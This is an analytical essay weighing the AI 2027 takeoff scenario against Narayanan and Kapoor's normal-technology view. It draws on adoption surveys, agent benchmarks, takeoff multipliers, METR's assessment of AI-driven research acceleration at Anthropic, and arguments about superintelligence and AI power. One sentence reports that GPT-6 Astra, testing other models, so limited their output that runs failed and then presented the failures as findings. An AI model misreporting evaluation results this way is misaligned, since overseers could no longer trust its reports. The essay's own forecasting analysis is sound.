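Bick and his co-authors have repeated the survey every quarter, so readers can check that prediction. The first row of the table below comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, and the last from their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. The middle two come from *Does generative AI save time at work?*, on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. In the series, adoption in summer 2024 is now given as 44.6%, higher than the 39.4% first published.

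| Measure (US, ages 18 to 64) | First reading | Spring 2026 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 44.6% (summer 2024) | 61.8% | Alexander |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (summer 2024) | 39.2% | Alexander, weakly |
| Share of work hours that AI assists | 4.1% (around the end of 2024) | 6.3% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Share of work hours that AI saves | 1.4% (late 2024) | 2.2% | Narayanan and Kapoor |

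Assisted hours have grown quickly, by about half, but from a very low base. Most of the growth seems to come from new users. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that the average time each work user spends with AI has been flat since late 2024. Existing users may still be using AI more, because new users tend to be light users and bring down the average. OpenAI reports in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* that people send more messages a day the longer they have had ChatGPT.

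Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers use generative AI in four out of five occupations, but the share exceeds 70% in only about one occupation in six, and in no single task. It is 87% among computer research scientists and 8% among receptionists. Researchers who rated jobs by what AI could do expected heavy use in clerical work, but the survey found much less. Bick and colleagues suggest that limited technical skills, compliance rules and worries about private data may explain the gap.

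Differences in AI use within occupations are even better evidence for the normal-technology view. People who do nearly the same work and have access to the same chatbots differ widely in whether they use them, so model capability can't be the only thing limiting adoption. Workers who use AI for one task are also more likely to use it for others, which suggests that people have to learn the tool once and then find more uses for it. If so, workers will keep using AI for more tasks for years, even if the models don't improve.

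Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reported that about 18% of US firms were using AI at the end of 2025, compared with about 41% of workers. The level among firms favours Narayanan and Kapoor, though it had grown by 68% in the year to September 2025. The gap between firms and workers appears to support Alexander's claim that AI bypasses institutions, and in 2024 Bick and colleagues inferred that people were using AI in firms that had not officially adopted it. But their survey also found that 83% of workers whose employer encouraged them to use AI did so, compared with 7% of the rest. Roughly four in five people who used AI at work had their employer's encouragement. Employers may well encourage AI where it is most useful anyway, but this is still strong evidence against the idea that workers were mostly going around their institutions.

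The best figure on productivity is the 2.2% of work hours that AI saves, which has risen by about half a percentage point a year. AI assists with 6.3% of work hours, which implies that an hour's work with AI accomplishes what would otherwise take about an hour and twenty minutes. These are workers' own estimates, and time saved does not always lead to extra output. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* cautioned that the gains might not show up in official statistics immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor think that some of the gains will never benefit society, because in competitive fields such as law each side uses the time it saves to try to outdo the other.

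Alexander suggests that the simplest measure of how much AI matters is what people will pay for it, which he says is growing fast by historical standards. AI companies' revenue favours his view. It partly reflects how heavily people use AI, which a count of users misses, and OpenAI's revenue tends to understate the growth in use because the company has been cutting its prices. But firms can spend heavily on AI long before they reorganise their work around it, as factory owners did with electric motors.

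### Which adopters matter

The two sides disagree about some facts. Alexander greatly overestimated how far doctors had adopted AI, while its use in medicine has since grown faster than Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested. Better surveys can settle disputes like these, and survey results for the economy as a whole have so far mostly supported Narayanan and Kapoor.

But those surveys can't show which forecast is right. In AI 2027, the decisive events of 2027 happen inside one company, and the wider economy doesn't transform rapidly until 2028. Programmers are affected sooner, with the market for junior software jobs in turmoil by late 2026 and hiring of new programmers nearly stopping after the company releases a cheap AI remote worker in July 2027. Even so, someone who believed the scenario could expect modest national figures for AI use and productivity in 2026. Showing that Alexander's statistics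 about doctors and lawyers are inflated doesn't refute his case, because it never depended on them.

The evidence for government, one of the adopters that matter to Alexander, is mixed. Senior officials were already using AI frequently in 2024, but government staff in general use it much less, and in Nextgov's *Survey* (2026) 45% of federal leaders described their agencies' software and hardware upgrades as incremental. For the military, Alexander mainly cites $800 million in contracts that the Defense Department signed with four AI companies in the summer of 2025. The contracts show that the department intends to use AI, but they are weak evidence of how far it has spread.

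The two sides hardly disagree about adoption within AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their essay that AI development already relies heavily on AI. They disagree with Alexander about whether that reliance can produce superintelligence, which can't be determined by surveying office workers.

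## Whether AI must learn from slow real-world experience

In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has to learn many important tasks by doing them in the real world, which limits how fast it can improve as well as how fast it can spread. Slow adoption would matter less if a company could build a fully general AI in private and release it finished, but they think no company can.

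### From AlphaZero to self-driving cars

Much of the history of computing seems to suggest that AI need not learn from slow real-world experience. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "ladder of generality", on which each rung reduces the effort of getting a computer to do something new. With machine learning, for example, programmers only had to collect examples of a task rather than work out its logic. This trend might suggest a top rung where AI does everything without further development, and in a few fields it has come close. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours, starting with little more than the rules.

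Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but it took more than two decades. Better software let engineers test the cars in more realistic conditions, and those tests produced better data for improving the software. Engineers had to expand the testing gradually because a car's mistakes can kill people, whereas AlphaZero could lose any number of games without hurting anyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument from self-driving cars to other tasks. They argue that many of the most important tasks are hard to simulate, and that mistakes made when doing them in the real world have serious consequences. AI therefore has to learn these tasks through real use, which people can expand only gradually. Since a general AI would have to master such tasks, they conclude that it can't arrive faster than this gradual expansion allows.

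Narayanan and Kapoor say that even in travel booking and customer service, where mistakes are less serious than a car crash, errors do enough harm to make it hard for agents to learn from experience. They call the result a "capability-reliability gap", meaning that an agent can often do the task but not dependably enough to work alone. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm, and privacy concerns may stop AI companies from pooling the data. New scientific and social knowledge is even harder to acquire because it often requires experiments on people, from drug trials to tests of economic policy, and societies probably won't let AI developers scale those up quickly.

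### Learning from fewer examples

Alexander replies on the AI Futures Project blog that teenagers need only a few months to learn to drive, even without regular practice, and that some can manage after 10 to 20 hours. Any limit the real world sets on the speed of learning must therefore be loose. He thinks AI took longer because it is less data-efficient, meaning that it needs more examples to learn the same thing. In his view, the essay's argument amounts to assuming that future AI can't become more data-efficient than today's AI, or at least not more than people. He sees no reason to believe this. People differ by orders of magnitude in how much they learn from an example, so the human level is an odd place to put a limit. He expects data efficiency to improve with more computing power, better algorithms and AI's own contributions to research.

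The time AI needs to learn a task is roughly the number of real examples it requires divided by the number it can safely collect in a day. At 1,000 a day, ten million examples would take about 27 years, but 10,000 would take ten days. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons why the daily number will stay low, but Alexander is right that this doesn't establish their conclusion if the number of examples required can fall a thousandfold.

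But Alexander goes too far when he says that everything reduces to data efficiency. Some processes are slow in themselves, and a five-year drug trial takes five years however much an AI learns from it. Alexander also treats social knowledge as a skill like any other, and suggests that a sufficiently data-efficient AI could learn a lot from ChatGPT's few hundred million conversations a day. It probably could, but reading conversations can't replace trying out a new tax to see what effects it has.

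It is also unfair to compare the teenager with a system that learns from driving data alone. By sixteen he has spent years learning how objects move and how people behave in the street, often from the passenger seat, and his twenty hours at the wheel build on that. But this does little to support the speed limit, because he did almost all of that earlier learning where mistakes did little harm. If low-risk experience can prepare a person this well for a dangerous task, it might prepare an AI too.

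The essay answers this only briefly. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any single breakthrough will make AI learn efficiently in every context. They point out that language models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks.

### What Cotra and Narayanan said would change their minds

Much of the conversation between Cotra and Narayanan was about how far learning in one domain can help in another, which researchers call transfer. Cotra asked whether AI could become so good at learning, through training on games, code and other simulated work, that it would need little practice in the real world. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against the speed limit, as would truly convincing simulations. He also corrected her summary of his view, saying that AI can learn to handle unusual cases without programmers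 always having to write special code for them, but that it will often have to learn by doing tasks inside real organisations.

As a rough illustration of the alternative, Cotra suggested that after ten million rounds of practice on video games, an AI might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world tasks, instead of 10 million, to become a lawyer or a machine-learning engineer. She described a range of possibilities, from someone inventing one brilliant algorithm in a basement to AI needing billions of data points for each job. She hoped that AI would need a great deal of data, because the main harms would then appear first in smaller forms and people would have many chances to respond. But she found it plausible that companies could make most of the necessary progress by running simulations and using AI internally. Narayanan agreed that some executives have this strategy, but he thought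 they had been forced to put much more effort into products than they had hoped.

Narayanan and Cotra also gave different explanations for why agents are unreliable. Narayanan stressed the harm that errors can do. He found research tools such as OpenAI's Deep Research more useful than a shopping agent because they produce text and don't take actions that could do damage. He had seen no evidence that more computing power alone would make agents reliable. Cotra suspected that AI lacked one or two key abilities, mainly noticing its own mistakes and learning from little data. Once AI reached human level at these, it might become reliable without years of collecting examples. Narayanan conceded that a long delay was only the most likely outcome and not logically necessary.

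He said the experiment most likely to change his mind would be one that developed a real-world skill purely or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint by talking to the client. An agent that could plan a wedding reliably but far too slowly and expensively to sell would also be "super convincing", since he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. Cotra then asked about a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 and could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want it. He said this would significantly change his evaluation, and that he would want to understand how half a dozen barriers had been overcome so quickly. He would also change many of his views if it turned out that AI companies were letting their own systems lead teams and move large sums of money.

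Cotra was less specific about what would bring her closer to his view. She had looked for a good measure of how efficiently AI learns something new and hadn't found one. Outsiders don't know what a company trained its model on, so they can't easily tell whether the model is learning something new or was already trained on it. Both wanted companies to disclose more about how they use AI internally.

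### Why they think no laboratory can finish AGI

In the joint statement on Asterisk's blog, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument to strong AGI, which they see as a "joint property of the system and its environment". So they expect that making language models larger in a laboratory won't be enough to build it. They think it will also take feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace.

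Narayanan had given Cotra the example of running a company successfully, an ability that depends on its surroundings. It requires an edge over other companies, so it is unclear how an AI that every company can use could give any of them one. Cotra mentioned a similar problem with Steve Newman's proposal to measure the share of live software issues on the website GitHub that AI solves. Once AI can solve a certain kind of issue, people will use it for every issue of that kind, leaving only the issues it can't solve.

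These examples show that a laboratory test can't certify some abilities in advance, but not that AI would be slow to acquire them. A new chief executive's success also depends on competitors and on a company's unwritten habits, yet a capable outsider may learn the job within months. Strong AGI must, by definition, learn as well as top humans. If a laboratory could produce such an AI, the AI could learn the rest at work, and copies of it could do so in thousands of organisations at once. Narayanan and Kapoor must therefore also claim that laboratory training can't teach an AI *how to learn on the job*. This is again a question about transfer, and calling AGI a property of the system and its environment doesn't answer it.

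### How agents have done at unfamiliar work

Alexander's side now has a stronger case on data efficiency. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently agents learn to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Human-level efficiency is therefore possible, at least in simulated environments where mistakes do no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed in the joint statement that AI might master this test by 2027 or 2028, so they can accept the result without giving up their view.

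*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test, using 240 paid projects that human professionals had completed in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. Half had taken the professionals more than 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. The team keeps 230 of the projects private to keep them out of training data. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

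By July 2026 the best score had risen to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that gain may have come from a better set-up, which gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its work. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newer model, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

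A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI needs a slow feedback loop in every trade. But the index leaves out much of the work Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to people or whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also made sure that the brief and files contained enough information to do the job, so an agent never had to discover a firm's unwritten knowledge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, concluded that even high scores on such self-contained tasks would not imply that AI could automate whole professions. It is also unclear from the scores how much of the improvement came from transfer and how much from practice on similar work, the difficulty Cotra had described.

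The research institute Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which came closer to the conditions of an ordinary job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models met 65% of the standards for human employees on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on tasks that required judgment or learning patterns from examples. Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then treated the failures as a key finding about those models. A later round of tests, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), included the newest models, and none met the employee standard.

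AI can improve faster at games. In the spring of 2026 the top models had trouble beating *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, but six months later they won more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. The contrast between AlphaZero and the self-driving car still holds, but it is weaker. Epoch has already handed one task, making basic charts, to AI because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try.

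The assistant that Cotra described to Narayanan now partly exists. OpenAI says that Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task in simulations. Few people would let an assistant with that score spend their money unsupervised. Both sides thought that in 2029 AI might still fail at booking a flight.

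In June 2026 Kapoor gave the example of a lawyer whose AI tools had become more capable but were still too unreliable for him to hand over some tasks. Reliability may be improving. In November 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) that the newest Claude was "almost" AGI and that its weaknesses were no longer simple errors or hallucinations. However, he judged only intellectual tasks done on a computer and explicitly left out dealing with other people, which is a large part of a lawyer's job.

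## Whether automated AI research would lead to superintelligence

AI research is one of the easier jobs for an AI to practise. Much of it consists of writing code, running experiments on a computer and reading the scores, so most mistakes harm nobody and results arrive in days. AI 2027 expects AI companies to automate this job before most others. It also expects recursive self-improvement to follow, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI researchers until it reaches superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the process would get that far.

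### From automated coding to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, divides the process into steps and estimates how much AI would speed up research at each one, which it calls the progress multiplier. If a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. The multiplier covers only software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI. It leaves out hardware because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas a better chip takes a long time to manufacture at scale.

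For each step, they also estimate how long people would need without AI's help if the company had no more chips than before. The table gives their median estimates.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Time to next milestone, people only | Time to next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the best engineer at any coding task in AI research, much faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 years | about 4 months |
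| Superhuman AI Researcher | Do the best researcher's whole job, much faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years | about 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Do AI research vastly better than any person | 250 | 95 years | about 2 months |
| Superintelligence | Do every cognitive task vastly better than any person | 2,000 | | |

By these estimates, the research would take humans 118 years in total and AI about one. But the 80% range for the human time on the last step alone is 2.4 to a million years. Even assuming a superhuman coder by March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence extends beyond 2100, which implies at least a 10% chance that it would take more than 70 years to arrive. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

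AI 2027 does allow for ideas becoming harder to find, and this is how it arrives at the 19 years in the table. It assumes that the field will have done about 10 years of work, at its 2025 pace, by the time AI matches the median researcher at a leading company. Matching the best researcher takes 5 more years of work, which increases the total by a factor of 1.5. The next gap is defined as twice as large, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, from 15 years to almost 34, which means about 19 more years. Each step is about five times as hard as the one before. Progress still accelerates in the forecast because the multiplier grows even faster after the second milestone, first tenfold and then eightfold.

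### How a bottleneck limits the gain

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that improving an AI's design can't remove the bottlenecks outside it. Some simple arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows how much a bottleneck can matter. Suppose that AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, and that the other 10% takes as long as before:

- Time needed: 0.9 ÷ 10 + 0.1 = 0.19 of the original time
- Overall speed-up: 1 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 5.3 times

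Even if 90% of the work took no time, the whole process could run at most ten times faster, because the other 10% would take as long as before.

In practice, AI progress doesn't seem to speed up as much as coding output does. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but nobody thinks its models were improving eight times as fast. The company itself warned that the figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

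Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that such bottlenecks exist. They suppose that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but AI research only 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss results and decide what to try next. They expect most of the gain to come from reorganising research around fast coding. A company normally spreads its chips across several teams, partly because if one team had them all, they would sit idle while it wrote its next program. If writing the program takes almost no time, the company can give every chip to its most valuable project for a while. Teams can also run smaller experiments and catch bugs before they ruin a result. This resembles the redesign of factories around electric motors, except that an AI company might manage it in months.

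The forecasters expect AI to take over the rest of the research as well. Once an AI can run experiments, the remaining work is mostly choosing which to run and interpreting the results. This work is harder to automate because it is harder to check. Tests can show whether a program works, but the value of a research idea may take months to appear. The forecasters give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be able to do this work. If it can't, the company could train AI on tasks such as managing a team of coders or predicting an experiment's result before running it. They admit that finding correct answers to train on could be a "huge conceptual blocker", and they give a 30% chance that the problem needs new science. They guess that people would need 2 to 15 years to solve it without AI, but the superhuman coder would be helping them. In the invented example, if AI also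 made the slow tenth five times faster, the maximum speed-up would rise from ten times to fifty times.

Computing power would still limit an AI that did all the work of AI research. If every researcher worked 30 times faster, each would have only a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of work. Based on small polls of researchers, AI 2027 estimates that this shortage would reduce the speedup in research from 30 times to about 7. It multiplies the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, and by another 2.5 for making them all as good as the best one. It then roughly halves the result because copies of one AI would share the same blind spots, which leaves a speedup of about 26 times.

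The evidence for these numbers is thin. One of the polls had six respondents, and the estimate of how much the best researchers matter came from eight of the forecasters' friends. Another method, which multiplied separate gains, gave 417, and the forecasters set it aside partly because it felt too high. A third method relied on asking five current or former employees of AI companies what would happen if everyone had 30 copies of themselves working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied that average by 5 and got 24. They raised it partly because it covered hardware as well as software, and partly because their AIs would all match the best researcher.

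The length of takeoff depends heavily on these multipliers. At a constant multiplier of 25, the 118 years of human research would take a little under five years. But a company that had automated all its coding could still need about 24 years to reach superintelligence if bottlenecks kept the multiplier at 5 and it got no more chips.

To get beyond 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on AI becoming far better than people at choosing experiments, so that the same chips produce much more progress. Their eight friends' median estimate was that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by average ones, with almost two thirds of that gap (on a logarithmic scale) coming from better choice of experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the top humans at this alone. They say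 that without some such improvement, progress would meet sharply diminishing returns. But differences among people are weak evidence of how far AI could surpass the best person. If most of the remaining uncertainty about an experiment can be settled only by running it, AI may not be able to choose experiments much better than the best researchers do.

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote of bottlenecks to both "building and deploying" powerful AI. The deployment bottlenecks, such as regulators and cautious customers, can delay superintelligence's effects on society, but they can't stop a company from building it in its own data centres. The bottlenecks that could stop it are limited computing power and the slow gathering of real-world experience, which Narayanan and Kapoor think general ability requires. Experience seems to matter most at the last step, when an AI that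 is superb at AI research has to become superb at everything else. The forecasters are also least certain about this step.

### Herding and gradual automation

The Knight Institute essay also objects that AI researchers herd around popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades, and the transformer design has dominated for most of the last decade despite well-known weaknesses. The number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that progress kept up. They cite an analysis by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more difficulty gaining recognition in fields that publish more papers. An automated laboratory that produced millions of papers might make this worse.

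Alexander replies on the AI Futures Project blog that conformity could hold back AI research, as it could anything else, but that the research seems to be going very fast by every measure. This doesn't fully address one of the essay's points, that the measures of speed may be misleading. His co-authors take the problem more seriously by reducing their multipliers for AIs that share blind spots. But a fixed reduction is appropriate only if shared blind spots just slow research, and research could stall if every copy overlooked the same necessary idea.

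Recent history suggests the field can still find productive new ideas. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models. These models mostly kept the transformer design, so researchers made large gains without replacing the dominant idea. No one knows whether superintelligence would require replacing it.

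The essay's other objection is that AI companies already use AI heavily in their research, so automation will probably keep increasing gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander agrees that there will be no such moment, but he writes that exponential curves are also continuous and "just grow very very fast".

Gradual change can also be fast. In the takeoff forecast, the multiplier climbs from 5 to 25 in about four months, or roughly 1.4% a day, and no single day would look remarkable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks self-improvement could lead to human extinction, also says that it has no single starting moment. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he still finds it useful to speak of a point after which people are increasingly out of the loop and each advance brings the next one sooner. So the disagreement is about speed, and the essay gives no figure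 for how fast a "gradual increase" would be.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best outside evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). For eleven weeks from mid-August 2026, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

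METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and the report states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

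The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case 1.9 is too high, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

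Outsiders could easily have missed the sustained acceleration, which appears only in the internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise unchanged progress.

It is harder to establish how much of the acceleration AI caused. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR's reasons for the 80% are among the redacted material, so readers have to take that informed guess largely on trust. The doubling was measured, though with wide error bars.

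METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears most directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

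### Why 1.7 times the progress takes far more than 1.7 times the work

Using METR's figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This fits a calculation that attributes 80% of the doubling to AI on a multiplicative scale, since 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.74. Taking 80% of the extra progress would instead give 1.8. Applying the first formula to the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, would give about 1.2 and 2.4.

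Lifland and colleagues stress that this means much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Her argument, applied here to the figure of 1.7, has three steps.

Progress comes from better software and more computing power for training, and AI researchers mainly speed up the software. Suppose software and computing power each normally contribute half. If computing power's contribution stays at 0.5, software's contribution has to rise from 0.5 to 1.2 for total progress to rise from 1 to 1.7, so software must improve 2.4 times as fast as before.

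Improving software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so doubling the work alone makes software improve only about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two). Making it improve 2.4 times as fast this way would take about 5.8 times as much work (2.4 × 2.4).

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of work has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take 4 to 9 times as much work, and she raised this to about 10 times to account for several months of faster research. She compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. She says the number is very uncertain, but it is close to the roughly 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff informally report from using internal models.

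Such reports may be inflated. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), participants estimated that AI tools made their work about twice as valuable in March 2026, and METR gave tentative reasons to doubt even that estimate. Anthropic's internal models may be much better than the tools those participants had, but staff impressions are weak evidence of a tenfold gain.

If Cotra is right, her calculation supports both sides. Research work has already increased tenfold, which fits AI 2027. But the pace of progress has only doubled, so bottlenecks have prevented most of the potential gain. This fits AI as Normal Technology.

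The estimate surprised the forecasters too. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed back the expected date of full coding automation, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. Less than three months before the METR report, the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues now calculate that AI's contribution is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and they expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Because the model was so wrong about the current speed-up, its predictions about later progress may also be wrong.

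Tom Davidson, whose model of takeoff Alexander once explained on his blog, considers the report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). A doubling of speed without a serious shortage of computing power rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, which he says some economists hold. It doesn't rule out a shortage that begins somewhat later, which he always considered the most plausible kind. He also says some algorithms may help only when companies train larger models. If so, software progress would slow without more chips, which matters because the takeoff forecast assumes no increase in computing power for training.

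### Narayanan's July 2026 keynote

Four months before METR published its estimate, Narayanan addressed self-improvement in his keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul. He acknowledged that AI was advancing very rapidly at software engineering and AI research, so his audience faced the question of how to adapt sooner than most other professions. He took self-improvement seriously but was not "particularly losing sleep over it", because he expected no laboratory milestone to end human work overnight. He did expect jobs to become radically different, and described a goal of "co-superintelligence", in which people and AI achieve more together.

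In their guide from the previous September, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement and that they kept finding more research problems the community would have to solve first. If METR is even roughly right, that was too confident. People at Anthropic still direct the research, so it isn't fully recursive self-improvement, but AI already appears to account for a large part of the company's progress.

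The METR estimate doesn't contradict the keynote's claim about jobs. AI 2027 also describes a company building superintelligence while the outside economy has changed little. Narayanan could therefore be right about jobs but wrong about what the laboratory could produce, and people would have good reason to worry about a superintelligence even before it took anyone's job.

The keynote also leaves it unclear when self-improvement would count against the normal-technology view. Narayanan's condition is that no "discontinuity" occurs, but he and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually, and Alexander's model contains no discontinuities either. If both sides are right about that, self-improvement could transform AI without a discontinuity. A better test would be the rate of progress, for example whether AI-driven progress at the leading companies keeps accelerating once AI chooses most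 of the experiments.

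## Whether AI could greatly exceed human abilities, and what power that would bring

A company that automated all its AI research might still gain little if the resulting AI could be only slightly better than people at most work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly this limit on AI's abilities. They also think people can keep power away from AI however capable it becomes. Alexander and Kokotajlo doubt both claims.

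### From intelligence to power

In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to rank species on a single scale. People who expect superintelligence often picture such a scale, with AI eventually far above humans. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate, which their ancestors couldn't do. By this measure modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology, and AI is another tool that extends what people can do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than those people.

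Alexander replies on the AI Futures Project blog by citing a 2017 parody, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses the standard objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size, like intelligence, is hard to define. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, and a hot-air balloon might have negative weight. A person standing on a train is arguably larger than the train, a parody of the idea that AI can't surpass a person who uses AI. Yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a human. Alexander thinks intelligence works the same way. There may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and nobody could predict much about either without knowing that.

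The parody is a good answer to the charge that superintelligence is a meaningless idea, but it doesn't show that AI will ever be as far above people as Mozart was above the shrew. The joke about the train raises a harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because a person with a tool is a useful unit of comparison only while the person contributes something. They concede that in chess, a person teamed with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. How widely their comparison applies therefore depends on how many other tasks are like chess.

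### Why people might already be near the limit

Narayanan thinks there are few tasks at which AI could greatly exceed human abilities. In his June 2025 debate with Kokotajlo on the Limitless Podcast, he said that most tasks are like writing rather than chess. A faster machine easily beats people at chess because chess players are limited by how much they can compute. Writers are limited by what they know about the world, by disagreement over what good writing is, and by how persuasive any text can be. Running an AI 50 times faster, or in a million copies, removes none of these limits.

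In many fields, he and Kapoor think, people are already close to the "irreducible error", the error that remains however skilled the forecaster because the outcome is partly random. Suppose a candidate really has a 70% chance of winning an election. A common measure of error, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected errors of a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, and a decent one, who says 60%, are:

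- Perfect forecast: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
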